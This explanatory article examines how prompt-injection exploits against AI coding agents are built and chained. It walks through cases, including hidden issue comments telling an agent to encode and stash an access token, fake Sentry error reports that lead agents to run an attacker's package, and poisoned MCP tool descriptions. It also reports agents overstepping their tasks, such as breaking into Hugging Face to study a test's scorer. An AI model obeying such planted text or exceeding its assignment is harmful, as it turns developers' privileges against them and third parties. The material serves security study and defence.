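# How exploits against AI coding agents are built and chained together

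## Coding agents and how they take instructions

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project and acts on it through tools such as a shell and a file editor. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations: tools that completed code as the programmer typed (2020 to 2022), chat assistants (2022 to 2024), and agents that open files, run commands and browse the web with little supervision (since 2024).

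An attacker stands to gain more from manipulating a coding agent than a chatbot. A manipulated chatbot produces bad text, which its user can read and reject, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a manipulated coding agent runs commands on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The reported exploits are possible because the agent does this while reading text that strangers can write.

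### One bug fix, step by step

The model in a coding agent only produces text. A program called the harness assembles the model's input, runs the actions the model requests and enforces permissions. The context is all the text the model receives at one step, whoever wrote it. A tool call is a request by the model that the harness carries out, such as running a command or writing a file. Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw share the same basic loop, according to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). The harness builds the context and queries the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. After running a tool call, the harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

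Suppose a user of an open-source web application files a public bug report, known as an issue, saying that people with a plus sign in their email address cannot log in. A maintainer starts an agent on her laptop and asks it to fix the issue.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the opening context that Codex builds, which ends with the user's request. The context begins with a system message, definitions of the available tools and instructions for the particular model. Codex then describes the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a process can reach, and gives directions on when to ask for permission. After that, it adds standing instructions gathered from several sources and a note of the working directory. Each message has a role, and the roles set an order of priority, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user and assistant.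 The assistant role marks the model's own earlier messages.

Standing instructions are often kept in a project file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness gives the model as guidance from the project's owner. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, still count AGENTS.md as untrusted, because the harness loads it automatically while the repository controls its contents. Attackers have used such files heavily.

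The model's first tool call fetches the issue, perhaps through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and a server is a program that provides them. Here, the server connects the agent to the site that hosts the project. The second call reads the login module. The third runs the test suite, which loads the project's modules and the packages they depend on. Other people's code therefore runs on the laptop, and whatever it prints returns to the model as text. The model then requests an edit, runs the tests again and writes a closing message to the maintainer.

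| Step | Text that enters the context | Who can have written it | Authority behind the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | System prompt and tool definitions | The vendor; authors of MCP servers | The maintainer's user account |
| Start | Instruction file | Anyone whose changes the project has accepted | The maintainer's user account |
| Start | The request | The maintainer | None needed |
| Fetch the issue | Report and comments | Anyone with an account on the hosting site | The maintainer's access token |
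| Read the module | Source code and its comments | Past and present contributors | The maintainer's file permissions |
| Run the tests | Output and error messages | Authors of the tests and of every dependency | The maintainer's user account, inside the sandbox if there is one |
| Edit the module | Confirmation or error | The harness | The maintainer's write access |

The text in different rows comes from different authors but has nearly the same authority. In a session that a developer starts, Bouras and colleagues trust only her request, the system prompt she has configured and her private settings. They treat everything that comes from the repository or from a command's output as untrusted.

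They also describe how a task much like this one could go wrong. A tampered test file prints what looks like a routine build-system notice that a signing key has changed and a source file needs the new value. The value belongs to the attacker, who can forge login tokens once the change is in the project. The case is constructed, but it would be hard for simple filters to catch because the maintainer asked the agent to edit a source file, and the notice mentions neither a secrets file nor a network address.

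Text that enters this way also stays in the prompt. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation at each step, and that each new prompt begins with the old one, unchanged. A sentence from the issue is therefore still in the model's input dozens of tool calls later, at least until the context grows too long and the harness replaces it with a condensed version.

### Instructions and data in one stream

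The harness and the vendor's server turn the entire prompt into one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which a language model operates. Roles are meant to make the model obey the maintainer's message and treat the rest as reference material, but the role labels are only more tokens in that sequence.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types something into a web form and the database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which pass the data so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. They can't apply the same fix to a language model, because all it does with any part of its input is predict the next token. He concludes that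 prompt injection may never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. The models did not separate the two even when the instructions were in the system prompt and the data was in the user's message. Prompt engineering, prompt optimisation and fine-tuning all failed to produce a model that did so reliably and remained useful.

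In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied the internal activations of newer models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the tag from those activations. Since the wording never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag itself. They then took a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and put all of it inside user tags. The probe still gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 2% for user text, so style had outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

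Still, current models do not obey every command they come across. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, a web page contained a fake user request to upload a secrets file, and all but one of the models complied in at most 2% of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

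Those low rates are open to interpretation. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have memorised what familiar attacks look like and have not learned to recognise where text comes from. They cite work in which human testers reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a good score on known attacks is a weak predictor of how a model will handle new ones. However, their probe needs access to a model's activations, which outsiders lack for closed models such as Claude, so for those models the explanation remains an inference from behaviour.

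### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, covers attacks in which someone's text gains authority in the prompt that it should not have. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the channel meant for the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the agent reads while working, such as the issue, a code comment, or test output. The indirect form is the main concern for coding agents because the maintainer has no reason to attack her own laptop.

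The damage comes from the authority in the last column of the table, and this problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When someone named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

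Hardy found no faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of whoever had started it, and it couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. He called it a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold another for its statistics, so access would no longer depend on file names.

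A coding agent closely fits the confused deputy pattern. Bouras and colleagues observe that the harness has the user's privileges, while the model chooses which files and commands to use them on, and a stranger's text can influence that choice. David C thinks the agent's position is worse than the compiler's, because an engineer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker might as well have direct access to every tool the model can call. Bouras and colleagues are more hopeful about the harness, where a check on each tool call need not depend on who wrote the text the model read. They accept that the model remains just as easy to mislead, and that an injection can still abuse whatever authority the agent legitimately holds.

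### Three places where agents run

How much authority an agent has, and whether anyone would notice if it were misused, depends on where the agent runs. The harness enforces approval gates, which are checks by a person or a program that a tool call must pass before it runs. Anthropic states that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. That holds only if the harness code works correctly, and researchers keep finding bugs in harness code. A disclosed vulnerability normally receives a public identifier called a CVE number. Maloyan and Namiot recount, for example, that CVE-2025-53773 let injected text switch off Copilot's approval prompts through a settings file until Microsoft patched it in August 2025.

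| | Editor or terminal agent | Cloud agent | Agent in a CI runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | The open project and whatever its tools fetch | The assigned issue, comments, one repository | The event that started the workflow, the repository |
| Can do | What the developer's account can do, less any sandbox | Work on a temporary machine and push to its own branches | What the workflow's permissions and secrets allow |
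| Who watches | The developer or a second model, call by call | A reviewer, mostly afterwards | Usually nobody; rules fixed in advance |

The first setting is the maintainer's laptop. According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a poisoned chat can expose access tokens and confidential files or lead to arbitrary code execution. Codex reduces this exposure. OpenAI says that by default the operating system confines it to roughly the current workspace and it has no network access. But Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the shell tool Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection.

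In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions. Codex has a similar option, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as changing the reviewer without granting new permissions.

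The case for replacing human approval is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic was arguing for its own feature and the testers had no project of their own to lose. Those caveats don't easily explain the decline over a session, though, and it is consistent with the approval rate among real users.

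A cloud agent runs remotely instead of on the laptop. With GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, the maintainer assigns the issue and gets back a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. GitHub destroys the agent's environment after each session and puts a firewall around it by default. The agent can access only the repository it is working on, and according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, it receives only the secrets someone has placed in its own environment.

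People control the agent's work at the start and the end. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that only people with write access can set the agent to work, that it can push only to branches reserved for it, and that automated workflows wait until someone with write access approves them. The person who requested the work cannot approve the result. In between, the agent reads the stranger's issue unsupervised. GitHub first strips out hidden characters, including text inside HTML comments, which removes instructions that a human reader would not have seen but leaves visible ones in place.

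The third setting is a continuous integration (CI) runner, the machine that runs a project's automated workflows, often with access to secrets. A workflow can start the agent whenever someone opens an issue, with no maintainer involved and nobody to answer an approval prompt. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code currently denies by default any call that would need approval, unless the owner has already allowed it through a rule or a program. Whoever writes the workflow must therefore decide what to allow before the issue exists. An agent that fixes bugs unattended needs permission at least to edit files and run tests. Some owners will go further, for example by using Codex's "never" policy, under which it does not stop for approval at all.

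A workflow may also paste the text of the issue into the prompt, next to the owner's instructions. The stranger's text then lacks even the label of a tool result, which makes direct and indirect injection harder to distinguish. The attack on Cline, a coding agent, began with only the title of an issue.

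## What makes several flaws an exploit chain

An exploit chain is a sequence of steps, called links, in which each link supplies what the next one needs. For example, an issue title can lead to theft only if an agent reads it and treats it as an instruction, the harness runs the action the model then requests, and the machine holds something worth stealing.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI, and found an attempt at such a chain. In July 2026, someone opened an issue on gemini-cli, Google's open-source coding agent, about API keys that contain special characters. In a comment that GitHub doesn't display, they instructed the project's duplicate-detection agent to encode the workflow's access token and save it under a name that looked like the agent's normal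 output. GitHub masks secrets in its logs, but the encoding defeats the masking, so any later step that printed or posted the saved value would leak the token.

| Link | What it needs | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker files the issue | A GitHub account | Text in a place the agent reads |
| The harness puts the raw text in the context | No filter for hidden comments | The attacker's instruction, in front of the model |
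| The model follows the instruction | A model that mistakes it for a legitimate order | A request to run a shell command |
| The harness runs the command | Permission to use the shell, and a token within reach | An encoded token saved in the workflow |
| A later step prints or posts the saved value | A workflow that contains such a step | A token where the attacker can read it |

The attacker can leak the token only if every row holds. If the harness strips hidden comments from the model's input, as GitHub does for its Copilot cloud agent, the model never receives the instruction, and the attack fails even if the other rows hold. This dependence distinguishes a chain from a list of flaws. When a project has two bugs that each expose the same token, an attacker needs only one of them, so fixing just one leaves the token exposed.

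A link doesn't have to be a flaw, either. The maintainers wanted an agent that could read issues from strangers and use a shell, and workflows routinely carry tokens. Someone auditing this workflow one feature at a time could easily find nothing wrong, just as Hardy found no faulty line in his compiler.

### Injection, tool misuse and environment access

The links in an exploit chain against a coding agent fall into three categories: injection, tool misuse and environment access. In injection, an outsider's text enters the model's context and steers the model. In tool misuse, the agent uses a permitted tool for a purpose its owner did not intend. Environment access is whatever the agent's process can reach, including files, credentials, networks and shared storage. In the gemini-cli attempt, the hidden comment was the injection, the shell command was the tool misuse, and the token and the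 workflow's saved values were the environment access.

Each part of an exploit chain is often harmless without the others. An injection into a model with no tools produces a strange answer that the user can ignore. Shell access is what makes coding agents useful, and it is often harmless when no attacker's text influences the commands. Tokens in a CI runner's memory do no damage until something sends them elsewhere or misuses them. But a developer may believe the strange answer and act on it, and a token with excessive permissions is a risk on any machine that runs other people's code, even without an agent.

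A defence that monitors only one part of an exploit chain can miss the attack, because each part looks ordinary on its own. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, gives an example from an authorised test of a system in which several agents managed customer accounts. The testers disguised their text as an internal task passed from one agent to another and claimed that a diagnostic was under way. The receiving agent then called its normal customer lookup with a classic SQL injection in the customer number field. A detector trained on chat messages would miss the SQL injection, while a detector for SQL injection would miss the disguised request. McHugh recommends that analysts list an attacker's goals in order, because a later goal, such as reading particular files, may depend on an earlier one, such as finding out which tools exist.

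### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a software developer who popularised the term prompt injection, offers a simpler test for one kind of chain. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read untrusted content, have access to private data, and be able to communicate externally. Without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to steer the agent. If the agent can't reach private data, there is nothing to steal, and if it can't communicate externally, the attacker receives nothing even after fooling it. Untrusted content is the entry point for injection, private data is part of the environment, and the route out can be a permitted tool or an open network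 connection.

GitHub's MCP server once provided all three capabilities by itself, since it could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests that anyone could see. In other cases the capabilities come from separate tools. Willison describes a demonstration by PromptArmor, a security firm, against Google's Antigravity code editor. A web page disguised as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The instructions led the model to collect credentials and code from the developer's workspace and then send them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site.

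Vendors promptly fixed almost all the earlier cases that Willison lists, usually by blocking the route that carried data out. Such a fix removes one link in the chain but leaves the model just as easy to steer. It also doesn't protect people who combine tools from different makers, because a new tool can reopen the route. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless". They include a request to a web service, an image that loads from the attacker's server, and a link that the user clicks.

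Willison also wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three capabilities. Newer models follow crude injected requests far less often, as the public competition with 272,000 attempts showed. The injection step therefore succeeds less often, but when it does succeed, the attacker can still take just as much.

A larger gap in the trifecta is that it misses the many attacks that steal nothing. For example, text in a pull request can make a reviewing agent approve bad code, which requires neither private data nor a route back to the attacker. Nakibly and Babo found a similar attempt against a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot turns its users' feature requests into GitHub issues, which the owner's coding agent implements. One user requested a new command that would also award that user a million points, and asked the agent to keep this part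 secret during review. For the attack to work, the agent only had to accept the request as a specification and use its ordinary permission to write code.

A large share of real attempts fall outside the trifecta. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo confirmed in issues, pull requests and comments, 19 aimed at secrets, while 16 tried to use the agent's privileges for something else. Eleven of those 16 came from one account, which filed the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories to make visiting agents promote its projects. If that campaign counts once, the group shrinks to 6 and attempts at theft make up 19 of 33, which still leaves 14 attacks with other aims.

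Willison himself wrote in a November 2025 post that the trifecta covers only data theft and misses other, nastier risks. In the same post he welcomed the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* proposes partly in response to the trifecta. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Because the third property includes changing state, the rule also covers attacks that delete, approve or alter something.

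In an addition to the post, Willison objected that Meta's diagram wrongly marks one pair as safe. An agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change state may do harm even if it sees nothing private. The game bot's coding agent had that pair. The trifecta therefore helps find agents that can leak data, but an agent that lacks one of its three elements may still be dangerous.

### The promptware kill chain

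Security analysts have long modeled intrusions into computer networks as a kill chain, a series of stages in an attack. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) apply this model to prompt injection. They argue that the injection is only the first stage of a malware-like attack, which they call promptware. They used their seven-stage model to classify 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Seven of those cases are attacks on coding assistants.

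| Stage | What happens | Coding-assistant cases that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 7 of 7 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or other controls | 7 of 7 |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which tools, files and services it can reach | 0 of 7 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive to act again later | 4 of 7 |
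| Command and control | The agent fetches fresh orders from the attacker | 0 of 7 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | 2 of 7 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data or remote code execution | 7 of 7 |

Schneier and colleagues write that "at least twenty-one" of the 36 cases cross four or more stages. Their case-by-case table lists 22: none of the three from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case reaches six stages.

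They read these counts as evidence that attacks are growing more complex, which is probably true of the attacks that researchers choose to demonstrate. But the figure rose only from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the later period, based on a few dozen prominent cases that they picked themselves. Their definition of persistence also makes it easy to count an extra stage. An attack counts as persistent if its text sits in an email, document or calendar entry that the application may retrieve again, so an injected issue could qualify if it simply remains open.

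Privilege escalation fits coding agents worst. Schneier and colleagues describe it as jailbreaking, which means getting the model to do something its safety training would normally make it refuse. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, while a prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, and an attack can be either one without the other.

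Coding agents routinely install packages, run test scripts and edit source files. If untrusted text gets an agent to install one more package, the request looks like normal work, so the model has no reason to refuse it. This is an instance of the confused deputy problem. McHugh calls it capability abuse and lists it separately from attacks that defeat refusal training.

The seven coding-assistant cases support this. Each has an entry under privilege escalation, but none of these entries describes using role-play to talk the model out of its refusals, as some entries for chatbots and email assistants do. In several, the attacker bypassed a control or an approval step, as with CVE-2025-53773, the Copilot flaw that let injected text switch off approval prompts. Such a bypass does give the attacker more authority, but that authority comes from the harness. In the other entries, the attacker disguised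 the instructions or overrode existing ones, which is hard to tell apart from the injection itself.

Safety training still matters when the request is openly malicious, like the fake order to upload a secrets file in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. So an attacker has good reason to choose a request that looks like routine work.

Schneier and colleagues allow for attacks that skip stages. They write that command and control is "not strictly required", and they treat reconnaissance as optional because an attacker who already knows the target can plan the steps in advance. The two attacks they work through in detail include neither stage. The only firm dependency they give is that command and control requires persistence first.

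With this answer, the model still works as a checklist, but its stages are not links in the strict sense, because most of them don't supply something the next one needs. For open-source projects, attackers can do reconnaissance that the model doesn't record. In nine of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo confirmed, the attackers named the target agent's real tools or output fields. Those names appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers had read the files before writing to the agent.

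The last stage can also start a new chain. Once a coding agent runs the attacker's program, that program can install itself and receive commands over the network like any other malware, with no further involvement from the language model. Schneier and colleagues find that most attacks that achieve remote code execution continue this way.

### Multiplying the links

Because a chain fails when any link fails, its chance of success is at most that of its weakest link, and usually lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker's issue reaches the agent's context with probability 0.9, the model follows it with probability 0.5, the harness runs the resulting command with probability 0.8, and the machine holds a usable token with probability 0.5. If the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is

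0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.18.

If better training cuts the chance that the model obeys from 0.5 to 0.05, the chance that the whole chain succeeds also falls tenfold, to 0.018. A tenfold reduction at any other link would have the same effect, so a defender can work on whichever link is easiest to weaken.

Multiplying the probabilities is always valid if each one is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held. In practice, people measure the links separately and multiply the averages, which assumes that the links are independent. That assumption is doubtful, because projects that let an agent run any command are probably also the ones that leave powerful tokens exposed.

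The averages would still be 0.8 for running the command and 0.5 for holding a usable token if half of all projects were careless, with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, and the other half were careful, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The chain would then succeed with probability 0.405 against a careless project and 0.027 against a careful one, for an average of 0.216. The simple calculation was therefore a little too low for a random target and far too low for an attacker who can choose a careless one. Attackers do seem to choose their targets, since 19 of the 43 confirmed attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

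Links can also fail together because they depend on the same text. When a second model reviews the first model's actions, wording that persuades one may also persuade the other, particularly if the same developer made both. Two reviewers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred only if their misses were independent. If they tend to miss the same attacks, they would together miss closer to one in ten.

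Finally, attackers adapt to defences. The 0.05 in the example would come from tests with particular injections, but an attacker can keep rewriting the text until one gets through. Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%. Even if the 0.018 stayed fixed, repeated attempts would raise the attacker's total chance of success.

Willison concludes that the only reliable way to prevent data theft is to remove one of the three capabilities entirely. If one link in the chain has no chance of succeeding, neither does the whole chain, regardless of how the other links are related or how well the attacker writes. But removing a capability entirely is difficult, because closing one network route doesn't stop the agent from leaking data if it can still post a public comment.

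### Agents that exceed their instructions, and people who misuse them

In an exploit against an agent, an outsider turns the agent against the people it works for. Agents also do damage with no outsider involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. Schneier describes an agent that left its isolated environment and broke into another company to steal the answers, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an effort to learn how the test's scorer worked. In both accounts, no attacker had planted text to steer the agents, which were pursuing their assigned task by means their developers had not intended.

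Schneier also mentions an agent that got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's bookings. Filtering untrusted text would not prevent either case, because neither involves an injection. Limits on tools and environment access would still help, since a sandbox can block a connection regardless of who or what prompted it.

A person may also use an agent to attack a third party, for instance by telling it to break into another company's servers. Jailbreaking matters much more in these attacks, because the user is asking for something that safety training is meant to prevent. If the attacker is also the agent's owner, approval gates offer little protection, because the attacker can approve the agent's actions.

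In all three situations, the command log may show an agent reading a credential and contacting an unfamiliar server. To tell them apart, an investigator must find out who wrote the text that led to the tool call and whose interests the action harmed. Nakibly and Babo apply the second test strictly. They don't count a hidden instruction as an attack if a project's owner planted it to test the project's own agent, but they do count one that an owner hides in a public README to mislead visitors' agents.

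## How outside text becomes an instruction

To find out who wrote the text behind a tool call, an investigator has to start with the channel that carried the text into the context. Channels differ in who can write to them, which determines how many people could attempt an attack. They also differ in when the agent reads them, which can strongly affect whether the model follows instructions in the text.

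| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, anyone with an account; on a private one, its contributors | When someone asks it to work on them, or when a workflow starts it automatically |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | When it looks something up or follows a link |
| Error reports | Anyone who has the application's reporting key, which may be public | When a developer asks it to investigate errors |
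| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool or MCP server | From the start of a session, whether or not it ever uses the tool |
| Live tool results | Whoever controls the service, test or build job the agent is using | In the middle of a task, in reply to its own action |

An issue fetched through MCP is technically a tool result, but the last row covers only text that a running program produces in reply to the agent, which nobody can inspect beforehand. Instruction files are another channel, but they already carry the owner's authority, so an attacker who can edit one has less need to disguise malicious instructions.

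Web pages are the most open channel. Microsoft describes the risk for AutoGen Studio, an interface for prototyping multi-agent systems. Developers tend to trust services that accept connections only from their own machine, but if an agent running on that machine browses the web, a page can steer it into contacting such a service. In a prototype without safeguards, this can lead to remote code execution.

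### Issues and pull requests

In May 2025, Invariant Labs, an AI security company, showed how an issue in a public repository could get an agent to access private ones. The attacker files an issue containing instructions for the agent. The repository's owner then asks their agent, which is connected to GitHub through MCP, to check the open issues. In Arif Playbook's account, *Github MCP Attacks*, the agent reads the issue, fetches data from a private repository and publishes it, for example in a pull request.

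The owner had asked only about the public repository, but the agent's access also covered private data, and an "always allow" setting let it fetch that data without anyone approving the individual calls. The GitHub server alone supplied all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta. Users want each of them, so the problem is hard to patch as a single bug. Anyone who gives an agent the same broad access and setting recreates most of the conditions for the attack.

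In that demonstration, the stranger's text arrived as the result of a tool call. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found a case where such text took the place of the user's request. Developers can open a GitHub Codespaces cloud development environment directly from an issue. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) reports that when they did, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as its prompt. An attacker could hide instructions in that description and get Copilot to leak the repository's access token. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

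Fewer people can attack a private project, but an attack on one can still gain a lot. In July 2026, Manifold Security, which sells security for running agents, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a platform where companies host code and run builds. *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attacker who can open a pull request in one project but has no access to others. The attacker writes an ordinary description and adds an HTML comment, which the website doesn't display. When a reviewer asks an agent to review the pull request, the server passes the agent the full description, including the comment.

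In Manifold's test, the agent started an automated build in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the attacker couldn't open, and posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read it. The agent had permission for every call because it was using the reviewer's credentials. Manifold considers this typical, since reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they review. The attack worked with both Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

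Microsoft had already built a defence against this kind of attack, called spotlighting, which places markers around outside content so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and build logs but not to pull request descriptions, and the gap was still there when The Hacker News checked the source code on 21 July. Closing the gap would not guarantee safety, because a model can disregard these markers just as it can disregard role labels. The test also depended on an agent that could run tools without asking for approval. With approval prompts switched on, the reviewer might have noticed a build starting in an unrelated project.

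### Agentjacking: a false error report

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running applications. When a web application fails in a visitor's browser, the browser has to send the report, so the page's code includes an address and key known as a DSN (Data Source Name). Anyone can use the key to submit an error, but not to read the project's existing ones. Sentry documents the DSN as safe to publish, which is reasonable for its original purpose because a false report would normally waste only a little of a developer's time.

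The risk changes when a coding agent reads the reports. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) gives the name "agentjacking" to the following attack:

1. The attacker copies the key from the target's website.
2. He submits a false error whose text resembles Sentry's own advice on how to resolve a problem.
3. A developer asks her agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry.
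4. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the attacker's text along with the genuine data.
5. The agent takes the false advice as a repair step and runs a command that downloads and starts the attacker's package.

The package runs with the developer's privileges, so it may be able to reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. The attacker never contacts the developer or breaks into Sentry. Sentry's server only supplies the text, and the agent runs the package in its own shell.

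Tenet reported an 85% success rate, but it is unclear whether the "more than 100" cases cited alongside that rate were targets or successes. Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, says that the tests covered more than 100 real targets and the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized* also applies the 85% to more than 100 organisations, which it says had consented. But Tenet writes that more than 100 agents acted on the false errors, and TechSpective (2026), introducing an interview with Tenet's Barak Sternberg, describes them as the agents of more than 100 organisations. Taking the figure as 100, Tenet made about 118 attempts if it counted successes, or succeeded about 85 times if it counted targets.

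Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations by looking for usable keys already in public view, a method called passive reconnaissance (Vaughan, 2026, *Agentjacking*). Only 71 of them, about 3%, appear in Tranco's list of the million most popular websites. An attacker can use a published key to submit a false error, but the key does not show whether the organisation has connected a coding agent to Sentry or lets that agent run commands without asking. The number of organisations open to the whole attack is therefore probably much smaller.

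Tenet sells security for AI agents, and its post concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is the agent's runtime, where such products work. Tech Jack Solutions notes that the findings come from a single source. Tenet also overstates its case by calling the attack invisible to every security control. According to Propelex, the failed attacks failed because some agents asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. Propelex dismisses this as a coincidence of configuration, but a confirmation step that stops the command is a security control, even if nobody designed it for this attack.

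Sentry's response is known mainly through Tenet. Tenet's account, as summarised by Forkast, is that it informed Sentry on 3 June 2026, and that Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's test. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* objects that this treats the symptom, since an attacker can write something else. Propelex adds that Sentry left the fix to the companies that make the models.

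Sentry has a good argument about incoming reports. A genuine error can contain almost any text, including commands, and the service has to accept it from strangers' browsers. But Sentry also controls the MCP server that passes the reports to agents, and could mark there which fields come from outside, much as Microsoft does for wiki pages in Azure DevOps. Outside text could still influence the model, but it would no longer appear as Sentry's own advice.

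Other services that pass on outsiders' text face the same problem. Forkast cites reports of it in Datadog and PagerDuty, which monitor software and alert staff to failures, and in Jira, which tracks tasks.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

Every MCP tool comes with a description, written for the model, of what the tool does and when to use it. A malicious description can steer the agent even if the agent never calls the tool, because the harness includes the descriptions in the context from the start. The hard part for the attacker is first getting the developer to connect to a server that the attacker controls or has tampered with.

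A server can also change after the developer has approved it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* relays a hypothetical example about an agent that handles a company's finances. An outside tool keeps its visible name and summary, but its full description now includes an instruction to gather data on unpaid invoices and attach it to a routine call. The user may see the task finish normally.

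Writing a tool description that works for every possible request is harder. The user's request, the system prompt and the other tools all compete for the model's attention, and earlier researchers had found that injections written for tool results almost never worked in descriptions. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) got around this using leaked system prompts. One model wrote a tool description to match the target agent's internal instructions, another scored the agent's responses, and the first revised the description based on what had failed.

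The researchers tested the method on simulations of Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Copilot and Trae. Each simulation used the product's leaked prompt and tool definitions and ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. They tried to make the agent request a malicious command no matter what the user had asked. The average success rate was 70% when they tuned the description on two sample requests, 82% with four and 87% with eight. The baseline method reached 50%.

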